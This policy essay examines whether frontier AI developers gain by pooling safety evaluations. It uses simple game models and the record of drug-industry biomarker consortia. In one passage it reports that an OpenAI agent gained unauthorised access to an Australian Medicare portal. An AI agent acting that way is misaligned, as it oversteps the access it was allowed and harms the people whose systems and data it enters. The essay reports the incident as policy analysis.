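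Axios reported that Hassabis wanted independent experts to hold a majority on the board, but the published proposal says only that the board would include them. An independent majority, with seats for open-model developers and power over the thresholds, would answer much of the criticism. Without it, the founders could face suspicion whenever a rival failed, even if their first standard was sensible. An agreement among members to slow down together would still carry antitrust risk.

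### How the candidates compare with the FDA

| | Power to refuse | Technical staff | Independence from developers | Says in advance what evidence is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Can refuse to approve a drug | Large permanent staff | Government agency; industry fees pay part of the cost | Advises applicants, then issues decisions any firm can cite |
| CAISI | None of its own | Experienced, but perhaps too few | Government agency that needs developers' cooperation | Draft methods, with no pass mark |
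| UK AISI | None | Experienced, with widely used software | Government institute that needs developers' cooperation | Good practice, with no pass mark |
| European Commission | Can restrict or withdraw a model after release | Own staff and outside experts | Government body with legal access | General duties, with no test named as sufficient |
| Private auditors | Can only withhold approval | Varies by firm | Weak if the developer chooses and pays | Only if someone else sets the standard |
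| SAFA | Not set out | None yet, but potentially well funded | Weak unless outsiders control the board | Intends to, but has published no standard |

The United States already has most of what it needs, but in separate places. The officials who held back models in June had the power to do so but no published standard to apply. CAISI has testers but lacks that power. SAFA might produce standards, but neither those officials nor CAISI has agreed to use them. The Commerce Department could connect these efforts by announcing which evaluation it will consider the next time there are concerns about a model, leaving a consortium to build that evaluation, and having CAISI check the method. The Commission could do the same in Europe with fewer legal changes because it already has the power to act on a bad result.

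An authority could accept one shared evaluation as supporting evidence about one danger, such as help with a known type of biological weapon, without requiring proof that the model is safe. Regulators accepted the kidney markers in a similar way, alongside the standard tests. The authority could also specify how many attempts and which tools the developer must use. The decision would be modest, but a developer could cite it the next time an official asked why a model should go on sale.

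## Whether frontier developers gain by sharing

Until an authority names a shared test it will accept, frontier developers need their own reasons to build one together. All of them could gain by pooling tests, but each could gain more by using its rivals' tests and keeping its own private. A simple game with invented numbers shows when a developer gains by sharing.

### Four developers and four tests

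Suppose four developers each hold one useful safety test. Sharing a test costs its owner 5, counting staff time and whatever rivals learn from it, and the test is worth 3 to each of the other three. If all four share, each gains

3 × 3 − 5 = 4

If nobody shares, each developer gains nothing. But a developer that withholds its test while the others share gains 9, because it gets their three tests without giving up its own. Whatever the others do, withholding leaves it 5 better off than sharing. This is a four-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, but all of them do worse if everyone refuses than if everyone cooperates.

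The developers can change the outcome by giving the tests only to those who contribute one:

| Number of others who share | Gain from sharing | Gain from withholding if anyone can use the tests | Gain from withholding if only contributors can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

With this rule, four developers that already share have good reason to continue, but the rule does not get them to start sharing. A developer that shares alone loses 5, and one with a single partner loses 2, so a developer gains from sharing only in a group of at least three. If it thinks that each of the other three will share with probability p, it expects to gain 9p − 5, so it should join only if p is above about 56 percent. The founders could remove most of this risk with a contract that takes effect only once three of them have signed.

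No access rule helps if sharing costs too much. At a cost of 10, each developer loses 1 even when all four share.

Developers also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each writes a new test every year, and the others stop sharing for good once anyone withholds. A developer that keeps sharing gains 4 a year, while one that withholds gains 9 once and nothing afterwards. If a developer values each year's gains at a fraction d of the previous year's, sharing is worth 4 ÷ (1 − d) in total, which is at least 9 when d is 5/9 or more. A developer that expects the race to end soon will have a lower d. The others also have to notice the withholding, which a developer can easily hide by sharing its second-best test and keeping the best one secret.

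In practice, some developers have better tests than others. If the developer with the best tests has three rivals whose tests are worth only 1 each to it, it gains 3 from their tests and loses 5 by sharing its own, even when everyone shares. It may therefore be the first to leave.

### Why drug companies had more reason to share

Drug companies were similarly tempted to free-ride, because any company may use a qualified marker, even one it didn't help develop. Merck and Novartis nonetheless supplied nearly all the kidney studies. One likely reason, which the game leaves out, is that sharing helped each company's own markers win regulators' acceptance. If that acceptance is worth 6 to the owner, a company that gives up 5 by sharing still gains overall, even when nobody else contributes. A regulator can therefore overcome free-riding without punishing anyone.

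Sharing also cost drug companies less than it would cost AI developers:

| | Drug companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| What protects the product | Patents | Mainly secrecy and speed |
| Other uses of a shared test | Few; a kidney marker does not help design a drug | Training better models |
| What a test reveals | Little, if the company hides the compound's identity | Which abilities the developer is working on |
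| Effect of a bad result | An unnamed compound fails | A headline about a product, or government action |
| Common losses | Failed trials, which every company has | Accidents, which are rarer and harder to predict |
| Useful life of a test | Often decades | Sometimes months |

AI tests have a short useful life, so a slow host could turn sharing from a net gain into a net loss for each developer. Esposito and Zhang (2026) note in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that models surpassed human scores on the language benchmark SuperGLUE within eighteen months of its release. If a test worth 3 when its owner offers it is worth only 1.5 by the time the others can use it, each developer gains 4.5 from full sharing but loses 5.

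The other large difference is that a developer can use a rival's test as training material. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 projects that release open models. One, from the Chinese research institute BAAI, said that within three months outsiders had used a BAAI training dataset to improve more than 130 models. BAAI was happy with this, but a company that sells access to its best model probably would not want rivals to use its test tasks that way.

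Disclosure can hurt a developer even when nobody copies anything. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the news prompted the Trump administration to become the industry's gatekeeper. Two months later, the government froze two of Anthropic's models. The announcement also advertised how capable Mythos was, so it did not only hurt Anthropic, but a rival with a similar result might decide to say less.

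### The 2019 case for cooperation

Much of the argument for cooperation between AI developers goes back to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time. They argued that a company that cuts safety work to move faster pushes its rivals to do the same, until all of them are selling riskier systems than they would like. To examine a bad case, they assumed that companies are interested only in profit, though they did not believe this.

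Askell and colleagues identified five things that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to a number in the game:

| Factor | What it means | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to cooperate | A high p |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all cooperate | The gain of 4 |
| Low exposure | A company loses little if it cooperates alone | The loss of 5 |
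| Low advantage | A company gains little by exploiting the others | The gain of 9 |
| Shared downside | Everyone suffers if nobody cooperates | The result of 0 |

They also argued that drug companies, which have good reason to hurry, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make them pay for much of the harm that an unsafe product causes. These pressures were weaker for AI companies, since customers could not easily judge a model's safety and much of the harm might fall on people who had never used it.

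This argument only partly supports shared evaluations. Askell and colleagues counted a company as cooperating if it invested enough in making its own systems safe, which it can do without sharing any tests with its rivals. Joint work on research and engineering problems was one of their four proposals for building cooperation, along with correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, allowing more oversight, and rewarding companies that meet safety standards.

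Developers have since done some of this. They set up the Frontier Model Forum, two of them tested each other's released models, and three are planning a standards body. But competition has also become fiercer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could still produce a race to the bottom, although Anthropic had tried since its founding to make companies compete on safety.

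Very fast progress could also discourage sharing. Askell and colleagues noted that rapid AI development could make the companies' choice more like a one-round game than a repeated one, which weakens the threat of retaliation. In 2026, employees of several frontier developers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A developer that believes this has less reason to care whether its rivals will still share tests with it in three years.

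### What pushes developers towards sharing

Rising costs are the most obvious reason to pool tests. As models improve, they answer easier questions correctly, so only questions near the limit of their ability distinguish good models. Few experts can write such questions. Esposito and Zhang examined pay for more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals who did AI training and evaluation work through the recruitment company micro1. On average, they earned 15 to 25 percent more per hour than in their main jobs. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

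These figures come from a company that sells expert labour, and they measure pay rather than what developers spend on tests. Developers seldom publish their budgets for evaluations or for training environments, the simulated workplaces and tasks used to train models, so outsiders can't tell how much money pooling would save.

The time and money spent on preparing data can also discourage sharing. In the interviews by Linåker and colleagues, organisations were reluctant to release carefully prepared data because the work had taken so long and because they thought the data gave them an edge. Yet they relied heavily on other people's benchmarks. A BAAI developer said it was "impossible for us to develop all the benchmarks by ourselves". A developer facing a large bill for expert-written questions might look for partners to split the cost, or might guard the questions more closely. Guarding them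 seems more likely when the questions are also good for training.

There is better evidence that one company's accident can lead to rules for all of them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that Australia responded in November by announcing mandatory safety duties for frontier AI companies. The duties, which will also apply to Anthropic and Google, include rapid incident reporting and independent evaluation of models. The government expects to legislate in early 2027.

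That gives every developer an interest in its rivals' testing, but not necessarily enough to make it share its own tests. Suppose each shared test lowers the expected cost of future accidents and regulation by 2 for every developer, including the one that shares it. The owner's net cost of sharing falls from 5 to 3, so it still does better to withhold the test. Fear of a common disaster will stop a developer from free-riding only if it thinks its own contribution will make a large difference.

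Staff pressure on frontier developers is visible but hard to measure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to begin designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved. The statement does not ask employers to share evaluations. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, so it did not come purely from staff.

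Customers and investors could reward developers that disclose more, but a study of safety policies suggests they have not done so very effectively. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best of the twelve policies on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

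Each company could read its rivals' policies for free, yet none had adopted all the best parts. Some had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. The study assessed documents rather than conduct, and a company may test more thoroughly than it promises to. Even so, making good practice public seems unlikely to be enough by itself to spread it.

The evidence on liability is mostly theoretical. A company facing lawsuits has a reason to test its models, but may worry that a plaintiff will obtain the results. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can't lose more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

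### How deep the sharing is likely to go

Sceptics expect developers to share only what they lose little by sharing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's account of the race but observes that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He expects financial incentives to direct the technology's development unless regulation changes them. 李 reports that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum criticised the planned standards body on related grounds, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organisation.

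Esposito and Zhang add that once a score affects sales or regulation, each developer gains by steering a shared test towards what its own models do well, for instance by arguing to retire a test that makes it look bad.

Felstead is more hopeful. He argues that joint testing exposes problems a single developer would miss, and that collaboration gives each company a stake in the others' safety. He is mainly describing what developers ought to do, but the drug consortia offer some support for his argument. Barrett considers the working relationships formed in such projects valuable even when the results disappoint. In the game, those relationships would raise p, the probability a developer assigns to its rivals cooperating.

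Much of the disagreement disappears when one looks at what each side's evidence is about:

| Asset | What the evidence shows | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and evaluation software | Linåker and colleagues found evaluation to be the most collaborative part of refining open models before release | Sharing could deepen, though closed developers may be less willing |
| Attack warnings and tests of released models | Forum members report exchanges; Anthropic and OpenAI published one round of tests | Sharing could deepen, though outsiders can't see how much takes place |
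| Safety policies | Stelling and colleagues found them public but often vague | Wide disclosure with few firm commitments |
| Prepared data and training environments | Linåker and colleagues found that organisations hold back prepared data; there is little public evidence on environments | Shallow sharing |
| Elicitation methods and unreleased results | Little public evidence of regular exchange between rivals | Shallow sharing unless the incentives change |

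The optimists' best evidence is therefore about tools that help everyone without weakening anyone, while the sceptics' best evidence is about assets that could improve a rival's product. Neither group has much evidence about what the closed frontier developers would do if sharing had fewer drawbacks. The open-model projects that Linåker and colleagues studied had already chosen to give their models away, so they were unusually willing to share.

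Partial sharing may also leave the race unchanged. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which developers publish all their capability findings. Each company's research then advances every company and raises a danger they all face, so no company gains a lead by doing more of it. In the model, companies that keep some research private regain a reason to hurry. If developers pooled safety tests but kept their other research private, they might measure the danger better but still develop AI just as fast.

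### Remedies for free-riding

**Contributor-only access** is the cheapest remedy, and the developers could adopt it themselves, but a developer can contribute a bad test. If a developer spends 1 on a worthless test and gets access to three good ones, it gains 8, twice what an honest contributor gains when all share. If everyone does this, each spends 1 and receives nothing of value. A consortium would need outside experts to try each test before admitting its owner.

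The rule also works only for material that members can keep from outsiders, such as test questions and transcripts, and not for a published grading method. Excluding a developer puts the public at risk, because a company that never sees the best test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may release a model that would have failed it.

**A custodian** can reduce what developers lose by sharing, but it doesn't remove the incentive to withhold. Suppose a developer that shares loses 10, of which 2 is staff time and 8 is what rivals would learn. A custodian that runs the tests and keeps the questions secret might reduce the 8 to 2, for a total loss of 4. Each developer would then gain 5 if all shared. A developer could still avoid the loss of 4 by withholding, so the custodian would also have to limit access to contributors.

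Secrecy also makes the tests less useful to members, because a developer that receives only a score may not be able to tell what to fix. If each test is worth 1 to the others instead of 3, everyone loses 1 by sharing, even at the lower cost. It would therefore help if the custodian explained failures in enough detail for the developer to act on them, while keeping the scored questions secret.

Public funding suits tests that no single company has enough reason to build. A test that costs 6 and is worth 3 to each of four developers is worth 12 in total, but none of them will build it alone if they can't charge the others. Esposito and Zhang make a more general form of this argument and call for sustained public or quasi-public investment. They would keep the current questions secret but publish how the test works, who wrote it and how its owners check for leaks.

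A government could also pay developers to share tests they already have. If anyone can use the shared tests, the government would have to cover the owner's whole cost of sharing, because a developer that keeps its own tests private can still use everyone else's. If only contributors can use them, the government could pay much less. For example, if sharing costs each developer 10 and leaves it with a net loss of 1, a payment of 2 would turn that loss into a gain of 1.

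A public body can hire biologists to write questions, but money is less useful for obtaining elicitation methods, because those biologists can't reveal how OpenAI gets the best performance from an unreleased model.

**A legal duty** can lead developers to share those assets. In the game, a penalty above 5 for withholding makes sharing the better choice whatever the others do. Existing laws are much less direct. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own policy. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. A developer can also reduce its risk of a fine by promising less in its policy.

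Amodei's November proposals would go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles, including required risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside each developer with the access of an employee. These three would not require a company to share its tests with a rival, but evaluators who worked inside several companies could use the same procedure in each, which would provide much of the benefit of sharing.

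Lawmakers could also require developers to insure themselves through a mutual company they jointly own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research. The members would share the cost of each other's accidents, so each would have a direct reason to help the others test their models.

Experience in older industries suggests that joint arrangements work better when a regulator backs them. Askell and colleagues compare the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on the industry's behalf. Observers generally consider the nuclear institute more successful, perhaps because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose serious penalties.

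A duty to share could still make the developers worse off. If each gives up 10 by sharing, requiring all four to share leaves them with a combined net loss of 4. The duty may be justified anyway, because the game includes only the developers' gains, and most of the people a dangerous model could harm are outside those companies.

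## Judging whether a consortium has been productive

Whether companies share by choice or because a law requires it, a consortium's funders will want to know if it has achieved anything. Barrett asked how to measure success, but his answer lists conditions that help a consortium succeed, such as a good convener and a plan for sustainability. A consortium can meet both conditions without producing anything that people use.

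A more demanding test is how close the work has come to changing someone's decision. The six levels below are ordered from easiest to hardest to reach.

| Result | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Meetings and papers | Minutes and publications, which prove only that members were active |
| Pooled data | Signed agreements, records from each contributor, and an analysis that no contributor could have done alone |
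| A validated tool | Error rates on data the builders did not use, preferably measured by outsiders |
| Acceptance by a decision-maker | A written decision that names the tool and its permitted use |
| Use in real decisions | Trial plans, approval documents or release decisions that relied on the tool |
| Better decisions | A comparison with what would have happened without the tool |

A consortium can count its own papers, but it is harder to find out whether its work influenced companies' decisions, because companies keep most of those decisions confidential.

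### Papers and pooled data

Evaluators often measure only a consortium's immediate output, such as papers. Europe's Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) is a €3.3 billion partnership between the European Union and the drug industry. According to Research Professional News' *EU medicines initiative assessed* (2016), evaluators credited nine of its projects with "vast amounts of new knowledge" because the projects had led to 546 papers. The projects had spent €217.6 million, or about €400,000 per paper.

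Science|Business' *It is hard to define return on EU’s €3.3B Innovative Medicines Initiative* (2017) reported that a later independent review considered IMI justified but found only limited examples of it meeting its goals. The review covered only the first half of IMI's second phase, when it was early to expect new medicines. When a campaign group criticised IMI, the industry's trade association, EFPIA, replied with more counts, including 69 new drug targets from over 100 projects. A drug target is closer to a medicine than a paper is, but the count does not show how many companies went on to develop a drug for any of these targets.

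Totals of pooled records can mislead too. C-Path's *Annual Report* (2025) reports more than 700,000 patient records, but about 386,000 seem to come from one project on newborns. A funder interested in Parkinson's disease would learn more from the number of Parkinson's patients and what researchers did with their records.

### How many tools regulators have accepted

The FDA's biomarker programme has accepted many projects but qualified few. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports 61 accepted projects as of 1 July 2025. Half were still at the first of three stages, the letter of intent. Eight had ended in qualification, the most recent in 2018, and four had been withdrawn or rescinded.

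The FDA then qualified three more biomarkers in the last two months of 2025. On 1 January 2026, it had 63 biomarker projects in development and 11 qualified biomarkers (FDA, 2026). It had qualified 20 tools in total, including biomarkers, questionnaires and animal models. *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Deo, 2026) reported that the total had risen to 22 by 31 July, with no new biomarkers.

Eleven qualifications is a small number for a programme that began in 2007, although the unfinished projects are not necessarily failures, since some joined recently. Europe's record is similar. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* counts nine biomarkers that the EMA had qualified since 2008. Of 41 early briefings on biomarkers between 2008 and 2020, only 12 led to a later request for formal advice or qualification.

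C-Path says regulators have formally endorsed 41 of its tools. Since the FDA had qualified only 20 tools from all applicants by January 2026, C-Path's figure must include other regulators or weaker forms of endorsement, such as letters of support. It may also count a tool twice if two agencies endorsed it. Still, C-Path has had more tools accepted than most applicants. By October 2024, four of the 19 patient questionnaires and similar measures it had submitted to the FDA's programme had qualified, compared with three of the 67 submitted by everyone else.

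A funder who counts only qualifications can miss successes, because the FDA also accepts measures in other ways. Pagliarulo (2025) reports in *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform* that the agency accepted a measure of the few cancer cells left after treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, by working with research groups outside its qualification programme.

### How long acceptance took

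| Tool | Time taken | Measured from |
|---|---|---|
| C-Path's kidney markers for rats | About 2 years | Launch of the consortium |
| C-Path's score for kidney transplants (EMA only) | About 5 years | Founding of the consortium |
| C-Path's four patient questionnaires | 5.6 to 8.4 years | Entry into the FDA's process |
| C-Path's liver-injury marker, GLDH | More than 10 years | First study |
| Hip bone density, from another consortium | 12 years | Start of the project |

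The table gives only a rough idea of which tools took longest, because the starting points differ. Applicants and the FDA both contributed to the delays. Collins and colleagues found that applicants took a median of 32 months to write the detailed plan that follows a letter of intent. The FDA then took a median of 14 months to review it, against a target of six. According to FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025), the agency received the full evidence for GLDH on 2 December 2023 and decided on 12 November 2025. The decision took 23 months, against a target of ten.

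PathAI, a single company, also spent more than five years getting a liver-biopsy tool qualified. Its former chief scientific officer partly blamed "not really understanding what the agency would accept for validation", according to AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities*. Disagreements between consortium members therefore cannot explain all of the delay.

The bone-density project, called SABRE, took so long mainly because of data collection. Researchers wanted the FDA to accept bone density as a *surrogate endpoint*, a measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about, in this case fractures. Doctors had measured bone density since the 1980s, and nearly every osteoporosis trial had recorded it. IFP, a think tank that favours reform of the FDA's process, reports in *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years* that the researchers spent about five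 years finding and combining records of more than 150,000 people from 50 trials. Some datasets had changed owners through mergers. The academics who led the work also had teaching and research jobs, and they raised about $2 million for the whole project.

### What happened after acceptance

Few researchers have followed tools after their acceptance. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* looked at the uptake of European biomarkers in clinical trials. The most direct evidence on American approvals comes from *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* (2025) by Yang, Bousnina and colleagues, most of whom work at the drug company Genentech. They searched FDA approval documents for the seven questionnaires that had qualified by October 2024.

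Three of the seven had helped the FDA weigh the benefits and risks of 11 medicines, always as secondary or exploratory measures rather than as the main measure of whether a drug worked. C-Path's four questionnaires, for asthma, depression, lung cancer and irritable bowel syndrome, were not among the three, although they had taken an average of seven years to qualify.

An individual researcher developed the most widely used questionnaire, which covers heart failure. Companies had included it in drug applications since 2003, but the FDA didn't qualify it until 2020, so qualification can't explain its early use. The FDA had qualified all seven questionnaires only for exploratory use, which gave companies little reason to design a trial around one.

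Yang and colleagues could have missed some uses. A trial that began after a questionnaire qualified might not have led to an approval by 2024, and approval documents do not cover drugs that companies abandoned. The search would also be a poor way to judge safety markers, which companies may use in small early trials to choose a dose. Even so, if companies had widely adopted C-Path's questionnaires, at least one would probably have appeared in those documents.

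Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) offers one explanation. Companies are unsure whether the FDA staff reviewing a particular drug will rely on a qualified biomarker without asking for more evidence. The white paper's working group included C-Path's chief executive and several drug companies, so these doubts come from people who know the programme well, though they also want more resources for it.

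The FDA is still collecting evidence on the kidney panel's use. In May 2026, almost eight years after it qualified the panel for human trials, it asked companies for more data on the markers and for their "experiences and challenges" in using them.

Evidence of better decisions is even scarcer. Bone density could eventually provide some. IFP estimates that using it could reduce a large osteoporosis trial from at least 10,000 patients to 1,000 or fewer, and its cost from more than $500 million to less than $100 million. If so, a single trial would save about 200 times what SABRE raised. These are forecasts. A cheaper trial is also an improvement only if it still identifies the drugs that prevent fractures. Fluoride, an older treatment, made bones denser but more brittle, and did not reduce fractures.

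### Programmes that closed or stalled

C-Path's *Our Prior Efforts and Closed Consortia* describes eight programmes that have ended. They reached very different rungs:

| Closed programme | What it left behind |
|---|---|
| Tuberculosis drugs | A laboratory test system that the EMA qualified in 2015, and several models |
| Kidney transplants | A score that the EMA qualified in 2022; the FDA was still reviewing the plan in March 2024 |
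| Data standards | Published formats; C-Path and CDISC dropped the brand but continued the work |
| Trials in children | A separate non-profit, set up in 2017 |
| Sickle cell disease | Six datasets covering more than 6,000 patients |
| Multiple sclerosis | Combined data; C-Path states the aim of qualifying a disability measure but not the outcome |
| Predicting drug side effects | A database and models from what began as a two-year demonstration |
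| New uses for existing drugs | A platform for sharing patients' treatment outcomes |

Closing a programme can be sensible. The tuberculosis group produced an accepted tool, and the children's group created an organisation to continue its work. The sickle cell group is harder to judge because C-Path describes its data and models without naming any decision they influenced. A funder should ask who can still use the data, since a closed programme may have no staff to answer questions or approve access.

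A consortium can also stay on public lists after it becomes inactive. A copy of the FDA's list of partnerships still includes the sickle cell, tuberculosis and transplant groups, so counting the names on such a list would overstate how many consortia are active.

### Why cause is hard to show

C-Path claims a part in both the polycystic kidney disease drug and the first new tuberculosis treatment in more than 50 years. Both claims could be true, but each drug also needed a company to develop it, patients to volunteer for trials and regulators to approve it. To show that a tool mattered, C-Path would have to identify something that would have gone differently without it. For example, a regulator's review might record that the agency accepted a smaller trial because of the tool.

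Evaluators can misjudge a consortium's influence even when the sequence of events is clear. In July 2025, the FDA let the company Entera Bio use bone density as the endpoint in its main trial, five months before qualifying the measure for everyone. SABRE's pooled analysis, already published by then, may have influenced that decision, but the formal qualification came too late to do so.

Consortia also choose which problems to work on. If they pick problems where doctors already trust the measures and the data already exist, they should succeed more often than a laboratory testing an unfamiliar protein, partly because of that choice. C-Path's better record with questionnaires has a similar weakness as evidence, because all seven successful questionnaires entered the FDA's process before the end of 2016, and many of the others started later.

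Companies that join a consortium also tend to be larger than those that stay out, with more data and staff to spare, and might have developed drugs faster even without joining.

### Measuring members against non-members

The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow tried to deal with this problem in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996) by comparing the fourteen founding members of SEMATECH, the American chip makers' consortium, with other American chip companies. They examined how each company's research spending, as a share of sales, changed after SEMATECH began in 1987. Looking at changes removes permanent differences between companies, so a company that had always spent heavily on research would not make SEMATECH look effective. Comparing the two groups over the same years removes the effects of booms and slumps that hit both equally.

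Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of what SEMATECH did. Members' total research spending should have risen if the consortium committed them to research they would otherwise have neglected, and fallen if it let them share research that each would otherwise have repeated. Their spending fell by roughly $300 million a year, while the government was contributing about $100 million a year. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members were probably sharing research. That weakened the case for the subsidy, because companies that save so much by cooperating should be willing to fund the consortium themselves.

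Members' spending would also have fallen if they had simply done less research, and Irwin and Klenow found no clear effect on investment, profits or productivity that could rule this out. Members had chosen to join and were generally larger than non-members, so anything that affected large chip makers differently after 1987 could look like an effect of SEMATECH. Non-members could also buy better equipment from suppliers that SEMATECH had helped, which would make the consortium look less useful than it was.

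That last problem is worse for drug consortia, because any company can use a qualified tool. Suppose a new marker saves every drug company $2 million a year. Members and non-members gain equally, so comparing them would show no effect, however valuable the marker was. It would be more informative to compare drug programmes that used the tool with similar ones that did not.

AI consortia could test more directly whether a shared evaluation improves decisions, because their experiments are quicker. A host could train several models with known flaws and randomly assign evaluators to two groups, one using the shared evaluation and the other its usual methods. If the first group correctly judged whether a model was unsafe 80 percent of the time and the second 60 percent, the host would have good evidence that the shared evaluation improved decisions, at least for flaws of that kind. Drug companies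 can't run such a test in a few weeks, since a trial may take years to show whether a decision was right.

### Where the AI bodies stand

| Body | Highest rung with public evidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium | Meetings and papers | Members presented findings in 2024 and are drafting standards, but have published no finished shared evaluation |
| MLCommons | A tool, partly validated | It has graded named chatbots, but its newest grading panel still makes many mistakes |
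| Frontier Model Forum | Pooled information, by its own account | Members report exchanging jailbreaks and warnings, but outsiders cannot check how many |

The Forum might belong higher, because the safety improvements it reports at member companies would count as use in real decisions. Its warnings can also skip the acceptance rung, since the engineers who receive them can act without a regulator's approval.

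None of the three has publicly shown that a government accepts one of its evaluations as sufficient evidence for releasing a model. By drug standards it is too early to call that a failure, since most accepted tools took more than five years. But C-Path's first consortium won acceptance for its kidney markers 25 months after it launched, and NIST's consortium is already older than that. AI bodies also have less time because their tests go out of date quickly.

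### Signs of failure in the first two years

A member or funder can see that a consortium is in trouble before a regulator makes a decision. The rough deadlines below suit a drug consortium. An AI consortium should aim to meet them in about half the time.

| By month | Ask to see | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The decision the tool should inform, and who makes it | A broad topic, such as "safety", with no user named |
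| 6 | The people with paid time to do the work | Everyone is a volunteer with another full-time job |
| 12 | Signed agreements from the members with the best data | Only members with little to contribute have signed |
| 12 | The intended user's written comments on the evidence plan | The user has only sent someone to meetings |
| 18 | A first analysis of the pooled data | Progress reports count members, meetings and papers |
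| 24 | Results from someone who did not build the tool | Only the builders have tried it |

Consortia can easily mistake having a regulator on a project for getting the regulator's formal advice. *Involvement of the European Medicines Agency in multi-stakeholder regulatory science research projects*, an interview study, found that few projects had used or planned to use the agency's formal advice or qualification procedures. Some project leaders thought that having an expert from the agency on the project gave them access to Europe's wider network of regulators, but the agency says it does not. According to C-Path's *New Paper in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* (2025), authors from C-Path and IMI's successor advise that collaboration alone is not enough and that a consortium should plan its approach to regulators from the beginning.

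Members can also watch what the others do with the tool. If a company helps build a shared grader but keeps using its own for release decisions, it may know of a weakness in the shared one that it has not mentioned. There may also be an innocent reason, such as the work of switching, so the other members should ask. They should also ask about a change of aims, especially if the consortium does not explain what became of its earlier work.

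These checks will sometimes give a false alarm. SABRE would have failed several of them after two years, when it was still collecting data with part-time leaders and little money. A funder who closed it then would have lost a tool that the FDA eventually accepted. It would have been better to hire someone to track down the missing trials, since one of SABRE's leaders later said that more staff for this work would have sped up the project.
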